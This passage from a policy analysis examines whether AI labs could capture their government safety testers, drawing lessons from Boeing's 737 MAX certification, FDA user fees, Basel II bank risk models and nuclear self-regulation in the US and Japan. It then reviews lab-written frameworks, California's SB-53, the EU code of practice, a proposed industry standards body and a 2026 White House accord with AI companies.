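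Political control could still make capture easier by reducing the cost of influence and the number of people a lab has to persuade. A lab that wants a civil servant to hide a finding has to risk committing a crime, so λ is high. With λ at 9 and $30 million at stake, the lab can offer only $3 million in value. If a politician can change the result, the lab can lawfully give to a campaign or praise the president's policy instead. If that lowers λ to 0.5, the same lab can offer up to $20 million.

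Laffont and Tirole left the president out of their model because political scientists at the time thought presidents had little control over the bureaucracy. That assumption does not fit American AI policy in 2026. But the model can still apply, because its "agency" may also stand for an agency together with the politicians who oversee it. On that reading, the testers and the White House jointly decide what to reveal, and Congress and the public may not find out what they withhold.

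Industry views can reach the president without passing through the testers, as happened with the executive order. A draft in May gave the government 90 days to review a model. Trump withdrew it hours before the planned signing, reportedly at the urging of David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had left his White House post in March. Frazier (2026) writes in *AI Cyber Risks Are Testing the Office Built to Coordinate Them* that Sacks claimed to speak for the industry and argued that labs were already cooperating and that the order might slow the country in competing with China. Neither Bessent nor Cairncross knew in advance that Trump would postpone the order. According to the Brennan Center, Sacks dropped his opposition once the review period was cut to 30 days.

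This comes closer to capture than the halt in publications, because a person with industry ties pressed for a shorter review and got it. But it still falls short of the evidence that Carpenter and Moss ask for. It is unclear which companies, if any, had asked Sacks to speak for them, and Trump had his own concerns about slowing innovation. It is also uncertain whether a 90-day review would have served the public better, since a long wait can delay the defenders who would use a model to repair their systems.

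The officials who gained control may also be easier for the industry to influence on technical questions. Cairncross told the Senate that he did not have a technical background in cybersecurity, though several experts in the field endorsed him. He therefore has to rely on other people's technical judgement. Moving CAISI's testers closer could improve his decisions if he relies on them, but if he listens mainly to executives, the labs' advantage in information will matter more than it did when technical staff ran the review.

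Laffont and Tirole found that the harm from several interest groups can add up, so pressure from labs and from politicians will not necessarily cancel out. A lab wants its model on the market, and an administration that wants to show American leadership may want the same, so both could prefer that a troubling result stay private. When the administration dislikes the lab, as with Anthropic, the two want different outcomes. A testing unit without independence could then be too lenient towards one company and too harsh towards another.

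Divisions within the government make lasting capture harder. Transformer reports that Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring its models, while another official pushed for industry-friendly demands closer to Sacks's views. A lab that wins over one official may lose its influence when another gains the president's trust. That influence could last, however, if labs used it to obtain rules or appointments that remain after the officials who granted them leave.

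Capture can also give politicians a reason to take control of a testing unit. If the unit recruits mainly from the labs and depends on their goodwill, an administration can plausibly argue that the unit needs closer supervision. The administration may be sincere, or it may want an excuse to remove people with ties to a company the president dislikes. To tell which, outsiders would need to see whether supervision made the tests stricter for every lab, but the White House told CAISI to stop publishing the reports that could show this.

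## Aircraft, drugs, banks and nuclear power: firms that shaped their own review

American testers of AI models depend on the labs for access and information, but they still run their own tests. Regulators of aircraft makers, drug companies, banks and nuclear operators have for decades given firms a larger role, letting them do part of the checking, pay for it or help set its terms. Crashes, drug withdrawals, loan defaults and reactor accidents have given investigators some way to judge the results.

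### Boeing employees who worked for the regulator

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve the design of every new American airliner and then certify each aircraft before it enters service. For more than 50 years it has used delegated review, in which a firm's own staff do part of the checking. The current version, the Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) programme, has been in full operation since 2009. Boeing chooses and pays the employees who take part, but they represent the FAA when judging whether a design meets the rules.

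Boeing provided the FAA with expertise and labour that the agency lacked. About 1,500 Boeing employees did this work for the agency when the 737 MAX was under review, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The FAA office that oversaw them had about 45 staff. Only 24 of these were engineers, six of them senior, so there were more than 60 Boeing representatives for each engineer to supervise.

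In return, Boeing gained more control over the pace and cost of certification. It was trying to catch up with the A320neo, a new aircraft from its rival Airbus, and wanted to sell the MAX as an aircraft that existing 737 pilots could fly without simulator training. In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of the project's 87 certification tasks to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before the MAX was certified, the FAA had delegated 79 of 91.

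The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which made it less stable in some conditions. Boeing therefore added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down without any command from the pilot. It relied on a single sensor that measured the angle of the aircraft to the oncoming air. The House committee traced how information about this software failed to reach the FAA:

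- In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly in a simulator, and called the result "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume a response within four seconds. Four of Boeing's FAA representatives knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that any of them told the agency.
- In June 2013 Boeing staff agreed to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system. The minutes warned that calling it a new function might bring "a greater certification and training impact". One of the FAA representatives agreed to the plan.
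- In 2015 another representative asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of one sensor. Boeing did not change the design.
- In March 2016 Boeing's managers approved a redesign that let MCAS move the tail further at low speed. Hours later, Boeing got the FAA's permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The officials who agreed did not learn of the redesign until after the first crash.

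A faulty sensor reading triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and on an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. The two crashes killed all 346 people on board.

Boeing's representatives were not required to pass on some of this information, so staying silent did not always break the rules. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who responded said they had experienced undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Before the ODA programme, engineers in this role regularly dealt with a contact at the FAA. Under the programme, Boeing managers stood between them and the agency's specialists, partly to save the specialists time.

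### Capture, or a bad procedure

The committee's Democratic staff, who wrote the report, blamed the crashes partly on "regulatory capture". They came closer than most accusers to meeting Carpenter and Moss's standard. The public interest is specific enough, since few people would dispute that the FAA should examine new software that can move an aircraft's tail. The increase in delegated tasks from 28 to 79 was a shift away from that interest, and the 2013 minutes are evidence of intent.

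The claim that Boeing caused the shift is the weakest part of the argument, because the FAA also delegated work for lack of engineers, and Congress had encouraged it to rely on industry. But the committee found that FAA managers sometimes overruled their own specialists in Boeing's favour, for example on the MAX's rudder cables and the 787's lightning protection. A shortage of engineers cannot explain those decisions, because the specialists had already done the work.

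The Transportation Department's inspector general (DOT OIG) was milder in its February 2021 verdict, finding that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established process but that the process did not deal properly with new technology in an old type of aircraft. The FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. It had relied on Boeing to say which changes were significant, and so had not focused on MCAS (Gates, 2021, *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight, urges further reform*). Boeing's structure also did not ensure that its FAA representatives were independent. The same engineer could design a part and then approve it for the FAA (Dowling, 2021, *FAA again under fire over MAX certification process*).

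These two accounts are compatible, because a firm can follow every step of a procedure that gives it too much control. Compliance with such a procedure offers little reassurance. AI reviewers could easily give a lab too much control in the same way if they let it decide which of a new model's abilities are new enough to need testing.

The FAA's defenders pointed to its safety record. In the 20 years before the crashes, deaths per 100 million passengers on American commercial flights had fallen by 95%, and between 2010 and 2018 American airlines had one passenger death. Delegation was in use throughout that period, so it can coexist with very safe flying. But most of those flights were on aircraft whose designs had been in service for years, so the figures are weak evidence of how well the FAA reviewed new designs. Both MAX crashes also involved foreign airlines, so neither counted in the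 American record.

### How the FAA took powers back, and returned them

The FAA withdrew some of Boeing's authority after the crashes. HSToday reported that when the agency cleared the redesigned MAX to fly in November 2020, it evaluated the design changes itself instead of delegating the work. But a Senate Commerce Committee investigation under a Republican chairman found that Boeing had still "inappropriately influenced" the FAA's simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure.

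In 2020, Congress made it illegal to put undue pressure on employees who represent the FAA. It also repealed parts of a 2018 law that had directed the agency to make full use of delegation (Elias 2021, *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification*). Boeing paid $1.21 million to settle two cases that included allegations of such pressure (HSToday). An earlier settlement, in 2015, initially cost it $12 million, after five years in which its gross profits exceeded $80 billion. Penalties of this size are unlikely to change how a company weighs a delay against a safety concern.

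The FAA also stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates, which confirm that an individual aircraft is safe to fly, for the MAX in 2019 and the 787 in 2022. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a MAX shortly after take-off from Portland, Oregon. Boeing had delivered that aircraft in October 2023, when the FAA was issuing every MAX certificate itself. Having the FAA issue the certificates was not enough, because they are issued at the end of production, when a defect may already be hidden.

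DOT OIG's *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024) found that the agency's checks during production were also weak. Inspectors had carried out more than 300 audits in three years, when the rules required 54. But they largely chose what to audit based on their own experience and that day's activity, and they seldom visited outside the weekday first shift. Final assembly of the 737 and 787 involves more than 6,800 processes, which would take 68 years to cover at one process per audit and 100 audits a year. The inspector general also found that the FAA had no criteria for deciding when to return powers to Boeing.

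The FAA began returning Boeing's power to issue airworthiness certificates in September 2025, when it let the company issue them for some aircraft on alternating weeks (FAA, 2025). In July 2026 it restored the power for all new 737 MAX and 787 aircraft (FAA, 2026). The agency said that over eight months it had found similar production quality in the weeks when Boeing issued the certificates and the weeks when the FAA did. Claims Journal's *FAA Letting Boeing Resume Clearing 737, 787 Jets to Fly* (2026) reports that Boeing wanted the change because it needs to increase production and deliveries.

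Having Boeing and the FAA approve aircraft in alternating weeks was a sensible test, and better than relying on Boeing's promises. The factories and workers were the same in both kinds of week, so a large gap in results would probably have meant that Boeing's staff were passing aircraft the FAA would have stopped. The test was less suited to showing how Boeing would behave after it ended, because everyone involved knew the FAA was watching. The announcement also gave no figures or threshold.

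The FAA argues that its inspectors can now spend more time looking for problems earlier in production, which is where the 2024 failure arose. Airways pointed out that the restored power does not cover the approval of new designs. But the FAA never fully withdrew Boeing's wider delegation, and in May 2025 it renewed it for three years. The inspector general still lists two of its 14 recommendations from 2021 as open. One would update the rule on how the FAA reviews new technology in changed versions of old aircraft, because the existing rule left a gap that let MCAS through.

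### Drug companies that pay for their own review

Drug companies offered the FDA money, and under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 they pay fees that the agency uses to hire reviewers. In return, the FDA aims to decide on applications by a deadline. In 2008, the fees covered about half of the $680 million the FDA spent on reviewing new drugs, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*.

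The law expires every five years unless Congress renews it. Before each renewal, the FDA negotiates its performance goals with the industry and sends them to Congress. The companies therefore help set the terms on which the agency reviews their products, and the agency would lose much of its budget if a renewal failed. The FDA can meet a deadline by approving a drug, rejecting it or asking for more evidence, so the fees do not buy approval.

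The companies gained mainly from faster reviews. The average review fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. If a drug sells $500 million a year until its patent expires on a fixed date, reaching the market 14 months sooner adds about $580 million in sales, far more than any fee. Patients also gain if the drug works.

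The FDA's first goal was to act on 90% of applications within 12 months, and a 1997 law cut the deadline to 10 months, according to the Harvard Gazette (2008). The goal is six months for drugs that promise a major advance. The 1997 law also let the FDA accept one good clinical trial with supporting evidence, where it had usually wanted two. But the fee system mainly changed review deadlines rather than safety standards.

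Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, examined whether review deadlines affected drug safety. After 1992, approvals bunched in the weeks before the deadlines. Compared with drugs approved at other times, those approved in the last two months before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons and 4.4 times the odds of later receiving the FDA's most serious warning.

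Withdrawals are rare, so the first estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.3 to 27.8. The interval supports the direction of the effect better than its size. If 2% of other drugs were later withdrawn, the central estimate would mean that about 10% of drugs approved just before a deadline were withdrawn, but the interval would allow anything from 2.6% to 36%.

The FDA objected that it could not reproduce the numbers. FDA official Douglas Throckmorton added that the vast majority of new drugs are approved at or just before the deadline (Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*). If so, the drugs approved at other times are a small and unusual group. Some may have been so clearly good that reviewers finished early, which would make drugs approved near the deadline look dangerous by comparison even if reviewers had not rushed.

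Carpenter's team revised the data later that year and still found the link. In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli argued that a follow-up paper from 2012 left out obvious confounding variables and contained several clear errors. Nardinelli, an FDA economist, had also written the agency's 2008 response, so he was defending his employer, but that doesn't show the criticisms were wrong. The bunching of approvals is good evidence that deadlines affected the timing of the FDA's decisions, but it remains unsettled whether they also made those decisions worse.

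Even if deadlines did some harm, the fees may have been worthwhile overall. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA*, estimated that faster access to drugs saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life. They put the upper limit on the harm at about 56,000 years by counting all the damage from drugs submitted under the fee system and later withdrawn. This is the best argument for the system, although the estimated benefit depends on assumptions about how much each drug helped.

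The problem that Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn described can arise even when reviewers favour no one. An honest reviewer with an unanswered question and a week left may approve a drug they would have rejected after another month of review. Safety reviewers of AI models may face the same pressure if a fixed testing period is too short for the most capable models. More staff would help, and so would a right to pause the testing period when a test produces a worrying result.

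### Banks that measured their own risk

A bank's capital is the money from its owners that absorbs losses before depositors or taxpayers have to. Regulators require a minimum, and banks usually want to hold less, because the same capital can then support more lending. Under the first international agreement, Basel I, a bank had to hold €8 for every €100 it lent to a company, however risky the company was.

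Banks had a reason to prefer risky borrowers, because these loans earned more interest without requiring the banks to hold more capital. Large banks proposed a solution based on their own statistical models, which predicted defaults from years of data on their borrowers. Most regulators could not match these data and models. Basel II, agreed in 2004, let banks use their own estimates to calculate how much capital they had to hold, once the supervisor had approved their models.

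The formula for a loan to a company gives the capital required for each euro lent:

K = LGD × [N((N⁻¹(PD) + √ρ × N⁻¹(0.999)) / √(1 − ρ)) − PD] × m

PD is the probability that the borrower defaults within a year, and LGD is the share of the loan that the bank would then lose. The rules set ρ, which measures how much borrowers tend to get into trouble at the same time, and m, which adjusts for the length of the loan. N is the normal distribution, or bell curve. The part in square brackets estimates how many more borrowers than usual would default in a year so bad that it happens once in a thousand years.

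The bank supplied the probability of default (PD), so it could reduce the capital it needed by underestimating that figure. Suppose a €100 loan has an average length of two and a half years, a loss given default (LGD) of 45% and a true PD of 1.5%. The bank needs about €8.45 of capital if it reports the true PD, but only €5.57, about a third less, if it reports 0.5%. With €1 billion of capital, it could then make nearly €18 billion of such loans instead of €12 billion.

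Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, tested whether German banks did this. For each loan, their data included what the bank had estimated and whether the borrower later defaulted. Supervisors approved the models one portfolio at a time, so for several years the same bank had some loans under the new rules and others under the old ones. Behn and colleagues could therefore compare loans within a bank in the same economic conditions. Simply comparing banks would have been misleading, because those that adopted the models were larger and had different customers.

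In a 2016 version of the paper, the risk estimates banks gave regulators were too low by 0.5 to 1 percentage points. Banks held less capital against loans under the new system than against loans under the old one, even though the loans under the new system defaulted more often. Banks underreported risk more when they had more to gain from doing so.

An honest mistake could explain part of this, since models built on data from the calm years before 2008 would not have predicted the crisis. But the crisis hit the loans that stayed under the old rules too. Banks also charged higher interest on the loans their models rated too favourably, so their lending staff seem to have known these were riskier. Plosser and Santos (2018), in *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*, found a similar pattern in the United States, where several banks often share one large loan. Banks with little capital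 tended to report a lower risk than other banks did for the same borrower.

After the reform, the big banks also needed less capital and expanded their lending, while smaller banks that could not afford to build models lost ground. This resembles Peltzman's point that large firms can benefit from rules that are expensive to follow.

Defenders of the models have a reasonable case, since the old rule was crude and also encouraged risk. Regulators kept the models after the financial crisis, but in 2017 the Basel Committee agreed that the capital requirement a bank calculates with them must not fall below 72.5% of what a standard formula would give. If that formula requires €8 billion, the bank must hold at least €5.8 billion, however safe its models make its loans look. The limit reduces what banks gain from optimistic estimates without requiring supervisors to prove that any particular estimate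 was dishonest.

A similar limit might help in AI safety review. If reviewers accept a lab's own measurements of what its model can do, they could still require some protections for any model above a certain size, regardless of the lab's test results. The drawback is that some safe models would be subject to unnecessary precautions.

### American nuclear plants after Three Mile Island

The most encouraging case is nuclear power. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Within the year, the companies that ran American nuclear plants had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a self-regulatory organisation through which the industry sets and enforces rules for its members. Rees (1994) described how it worked in *Hostages of Each Other*. The title refers to the operators' belief that one more serious accident anywhere could put them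 all out of business.

Nuclear plant operators gave the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) access to their plants and lent it their best engineers. Teams that included staff from other companies visited each plant and graded it from 1 to 5. At an annual meeting, INPO's president showed the chief executives how their plants compared, so the head of a badly run plant had to face the people whose business it endangered. The operators' joint insurer required INPO membership and considered the grades when it set premiums, which gave executives a reason to improve even if embarrassment in front of their peers didn't move them.

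In return, the industry gained a chance to survive and some freedom from new rules. In 1985 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the government regulator, chose to rely on INPO's scheme for training plant workers instead of issuing binding rules. A federal appeals court ruled in 1990 that Congress had required binding rules, and the NRC issued them in 1993. The NRC also handed over some of its work, then, but it kept its legal safety requirements, and INPO's standards supplemented them.

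Safety improved a great deal. Emergency shutdowns, a common sign that something has gone wrong, fell from about seven per reactor a year in 1980 to fewer than two in the early 1990s. It is hard to determine how much of this INPO achieved, because the NRC also tightened its rules after the accident, operators gained experience, and every shutdown costs a plant money. Every operator joined INPO, so there were no similar plants outside it to compare.

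Rees's account of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania is better evidence of how the system worked. Peer pressure achieved little there until the government closed the plant. INPO had criticised the plant's management for years. In 1987 the NRC learned that operators had been sleeping in the control room, and ordered the plant to shut down. INPO then pressed the company's directors to change its leadership, and the chief executive and the president left in 1988. Rees called the NRC the "gorilla in the closet", because INPO's members knew the NRC would step in if they ignored INPO.

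INPO's critics object mainly to its secrecy. INPO does not publish its grades, and in 1992 a federal appeals court let the NRC withhold reports that INPO had given it voluntarily. Defenders reply that plant staff speak more openly when their admissions stay confidential, much as Braithwaite found among staff in coal mines and nursing homes. The system can also miss serious problems. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a hole almost through the reactor's steel lid. Neither INPO nor the NRC had noticed the years of corrosion. The NRC had also let the plant delay an inspection, and the NRC's inspector general concluded that it did so largely to save the owner money.

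### Japanese nuclear plants before Fukushima

Japan's nuclear operators had at least as much expertise as American operators. Their regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, relied heavily on that expertise and belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. In March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant and cut off its power, and three reactors melted down. More than 150,000 people had to leave their homes.

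In 2012, a commission appointed by Japan's parliament called the Fukushima nuclear disaster man-made and blamed "collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO", the company that ran the plant. It found that the regulator and TEPCO had known since 2006 that a tsunami higher than the site could cut off all power, but the regulator did not require TEPCO to prepare for one. In the early 1990s, another official body considered whether plants should prepare for a long loss of power, and it asked the operators to help write the justification for not requiring it.

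The operators gained time and avoided expensive building work. In 2008 TEPCO's engineers calculated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres at the Fukushima Daiichi plant, where the reactor buildings stood about 10 metres above the sea. The company asked for further study instead of building defences. It gave the regulator the 15.7-metre figure on 7 March 2011, four days before the disaster.

TEPCO's defenders argue that the calculation rested on a disputed earthquake forecast, and that any wall planned at the time might not have stopped the wave. In 2019 a Tokyo court acquitted three former executives of criminal negligence, finding that they could not have foreseen the tsunami with enough certainty to be obliged to shut the plant. Higher courts upheld the decision. But a criminal conviction requires proof against individuals, while a regulator can demand waterproof doors or a generator on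 higher ground when a danger is merely plausible. These measures would have cost far less than a shutdown.

### What American nuclear operators had that the others lacked

| Case | Who did the checking | What a bad result cost the firm | Who could overrule the industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| American nuclear plants | INPO teams with staff from other operators, and the NRC's own inspectors | Embarrassment, higher premiums, possible closure | The NRC, which closed Peach Bottom |
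| Boeing | Mostly Boeing employees | Delay, redesign and extra pilot training | The FAA, with 24 engineers to oversee Boeing |
| Drugs | FDA staff, partly paid from company fees | Delay or rejection | The FDA, working to deadlines |
| German banks | The banks' own models | More capital | Supervisors, who could not easily tell when an estimate was too low |
| Japanese nuclear plants | The regulator, relying on operators' expertise | Building work, possible closure | An agency inside the ministry that promoted nuclear power |

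INPO's inspectors had more reason to be strict than Boeing's representatives did. An engineer on loan from another company lost nothing by giving a plant a low grade, and an accident there would have hurt his own employer. Boeing's representatives worked for the company that would have to pay for any redesign. The German banks were in a similar position to Boeing, since their own employees estimated the risk and a low estimate saved the bank capital.

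The companies' shared fear of an accident cannot be the whole explanation, because Japanese operators also depended on public trust in nuclear power and had set up an industry institute for plant safety in 2005. The same fear can also lead companies to hide problems together. Admitting that one Japanese plant needed protection from a larger tsunami would have raised doubts about the others. American operators had just seen an accident that made denial impossible, and they faced a regulator willing to close a plant.

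It also mattered whether a firm's or industry's judgement supplemented the public requirement or replaced it, because when it replaces the requirement, an error or a lie removes the protection altogether. INPO could add to the legal minimum but not lower it, so a lenient grade left the NRC's requirements in place. By contrast, Boeing's description of MCAS affected how closely the FAA looked at it, and a German bank's estimate directly reduced the capital it had to hold.

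The drug system has features of both groups. Companies influence the timetable and their fees pay many of the reviewers, but the reviewers work for the government and examine the trial data themselves. The evidence of harm is weaker than for the MAX or Fukushima. This suggests that industry funding is less dangerous than industry control over the findings, at least when companies owe the fee whatever the decision.

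AI labs have some of what made INPO work. A catastrophe caused by one lab's model could bring severe restrictions on all of them, and they employ people who could inspect one another's work. But they have no regulator like the NRC, with its own inspectors and clear legal power to stop unsafe work, to back up an industry-run standards body. They would also need a common measure of small failures, like the number of emergency shutdowns at reactors.

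Nuclear operators also competed less than AI labs do. In the 1980s most American operators were local monopolies that could usually recover their costs from customers, and none lost business to a neighbour while it repaired a plant. They could share their best safety practices without helping a rival. AI labs compete for the same customers and researchers, as Boeing competed with Airbus, so a lab that inspected a rival's model might learn valuable secrets or gain from finding a reason to delay it. Inspectors from rival labs would therefore have to be limited in what they could see and barred from deciding release dates.

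## How AI labs shape the standards for their own review

AI labs began writing their own standards before any legal minimum existed, and legislators later borrowed from them. American nuclear operators, by contrast, added their standards to a minimum that the government enforced. The labs' early influence was hard to avoid, because in 2023 few people outside them had tested a frontier model for catastrophic risks. That influence would amount to capture if the labs used it to get weaker rules than the public would otherwise have had.

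### From company policy to California law

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. One was to have internal and external experts attack each model before release to find its dangers. The commitments did not specify which dangers would be serious enough to stop a release.

Two months later Anthropic offered an answer in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sorted models into safety levels by what they could do. If tests showed that a model had reached a higher level, Anthropic promised to strengthen its security and safeguards before going further. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published frameworks with the same if-then structure over the next eight months. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks of their own.

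California then made this practice a legal duty. SB-53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe the thresholds the developer uses to judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. These may include "multiple-tiered thresholds", the method used in Anthropic's policy. The developer sets the thresholds and can change them if it publishes the revised framework and a justification within 30 days.

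The clause is good evidence that the labs influenced the form of the law, but weaker evidence of capture. A legislator might have chosen the same approach without any lobbying, since nobody had a better-tested one. SB-53 also added measures that the voluntary frameworks lacked, including fines, a requirement to report serious incidents to the state, and protection for whistleblowers.

SB 1047, a California bill from a year earlier that Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would also have let developers write their own safety plans, but it would have required yearly outside audits and the ability to shut a model down. OpenAI opposed that bill. Anthropic asked for changes, got several, and then wrote that the benefits probably outweighed the costs. Anthropic later endorsed SB-53, which requires neither the audits nor the shutdown ability.

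This was a shift towards what the industry wanted, and lobbying plausibly contributed. But Newsom said he vetoed SB 1047 because it singled out expensive models instead of risky uses, and a group of academics he asked for advice recommended starting with transparency. It is hard to tell how much of the shift the labs caused.

In August 2025, OpenAI asked Newsom to treat a lab as complying with California's rules if it had signed the European Union's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. Such a clause would have rewarded voluntary testing with an exemption from state law. The legislature passed SB-53 without it. A state office may accept equivalent federal rules in place of the state's own incident reports, but a lab with a testing agreement must still publish a framework and follow it.

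In June 2026, OpenAI proposed a federal framework based on state law. Khan (2026), in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, describes the plan as a "reverse federalism" that would codify recent and pending state laws. In the plan, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI argues that many building blocks of a federal framework already exist, and points to the White House commitments and the labs' partnerships with CAISI. OpenAI is thus using promises that the labs made voluntarily in 2023 to argue for what a federal law should contain. Such a law would help people in states without any AI law, but it could be a loss for everyone else if Congress also barred states from going further.

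### A stricter yardstick in Europe

The European Union started from the same company practice but kept more control over the result. Its AI Act places binding duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. A Code of Practice published in July 2025 describes one way to fulfil them. Independent experts drafted the code, with comments from about 1,000 participants, and the Act expressly allowed the companies to take part.

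Developers who sign the code's safety chapter must give the EU AI Office a framework with tiers of risk, so the labs' method became part of European rules too. But the drafters often set the standard above current practice by requiring the "state of the art". The code's glossary defines this as going beyond "best practice", which is what developers of such models accept as best. In most cases a signatory must also bring in qualified outside evaluators.

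OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Meta must still show by some other means that it complies with the Act, whereas a lab can ignore a voluntary American standard it dislikes.

### The plan for an AI version of FINRA

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a Frontier AI Standards Body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the self-regulatory organisation that oversees American brokers under SEC supervision. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, a Council on Foreign Relations article by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, describes how it would work. Labs would submit a model up to 30 days before release, and the body would test it for dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and deception. Participation would be voluntary at first, then become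 a condition of releasing a model in the United States once the process had been shown to work.

Three days after Hassabis published the plan, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar proposal that Treasury Secretary Bessent had helped develop. In September OpenAI announced that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Hassabis expected industry to provide most of the money, because the body would need the best specialists and a lot of computing power. This argument is hard to dismiss, given that CAISI has about $10 million a year.

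FINRA is also funded by its members, but brokers who deal with the public generally have to join it, and the SEC must approve its rules. INPO, the nuclear operators' institute, depended heavily on its regulator's backing. No federal agency has clear legal power to approve safety standards for AI models, so a similar body for AI might be funded by the industry without a government agency approving its standards.

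Who votes on the standards could matter as much as who pays. Suppose six labs must decide how many weeks of testing a model needs, and the most they would accept is 2, 3, 4, 6, 7 and 9 weeks respectively. The longest requirement that can pass is 2 weeks if all six must agree, or 4 weeks if four votes are enough. If seven public members who would each accept 10 weeks join the vote, and a majority of the 13 decides, they can pass a 10-week requirement without any lab's support.

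FINRA has a rule of this kind, under which public governors must outnumber those from the industry. Nguyen and colleagues warn of "composition drift", in which public members' own conflicts of interest gradually move the board away from the public's priorities. In the example, if one public member comes to prefer 4 weeks, the strictest rule that can get seven votes falls from 10 weeks to 9. If two do, it falls to 7, and if three do, to 6. The public members would still outnumber the labs throughout. (Longer tests are not always better, but the same arithmetic applies to any requirement that some labs find too strict.)

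Nguyen had been the NSA's chief AI officer, and Tabassi the chief AI adviser at the government's main standards institute. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy think a body like FINRA could be a reasonable choice, depending on its design. Their main condition is that AI companies should not fund decisions about what "safe" and "tested" mean. The companies could instead pay for shared testing equipment, for example through MLCommons, an engineering group that runs AI benchmarks. The three compare AI companies that fund their own evaluators to banks that paid for credit ratings before the 2008 crisis.

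Separating the money in this way would deal with the most obvious conflict of interest, but reviewers would still depend on the labs for expertise and access. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that people able to test frontier models increasingly work in the private sector, and that labs currently grant access one release at a time, under non-disclosure agreements. They also raise a difficulty that FINRA never had. A body with early access to every leading model would be a prime target for spies, and some of its findings might have to be classified. Secrecy would then make it harder for outsiders to check whether the standards had become too lenient.

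Smaller developers have a different complaint. Two days before OpenAI's announcement, Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian company Cohere, accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He wrote that he accepted the need for guardrails but disputed "who writes them, who gets to participate". *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that smaller labs had also been unhappy that the White House kept its August framework private.

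Cohere has its own interest here. It came last when Stelling and colleagues graded safety frameworks, so a standard based on the leading labs' practice would require more new work from Cohere than from those labs. Gomez may still be right, because a strict standard can both protect the public and burden smaller rivals. One would need to see the requirements to judge which effect is larger.

### The Accord on Super Intelligence

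Two weeks after the announcement about the standards body, the White House obtained a broader promise. On 29 September 2026, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six company leaders: Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the same companies and explains that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. Microsoft and Amazon are not on the list.

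Some accounts instead describe a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*; The American Bazaar, *Trump creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to coordinate US AI strategy*, 2026). The companies, meeting and four-part plan are the same, so the two names almost certainly refer to one document. It is two pages long, including the signatures.

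Under the accord, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, and keep it from breaking into other systems;
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether staff fix the problems;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board, which receives reports from everyone else.

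As Mascellino describes them, these layers specify who should look for problems, but not which findings would be serious enough to delay a model. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, and said it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Because the meetings have no voting rule and any company can leave, they may produce only what the least willing company accepts, as in the example where all six labs must agree.

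The accord originally had no dates, but the White House published some on 3 December after a meeting with the six companies. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire its outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it also aims to convene the board committee by then. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports these dates and adds that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

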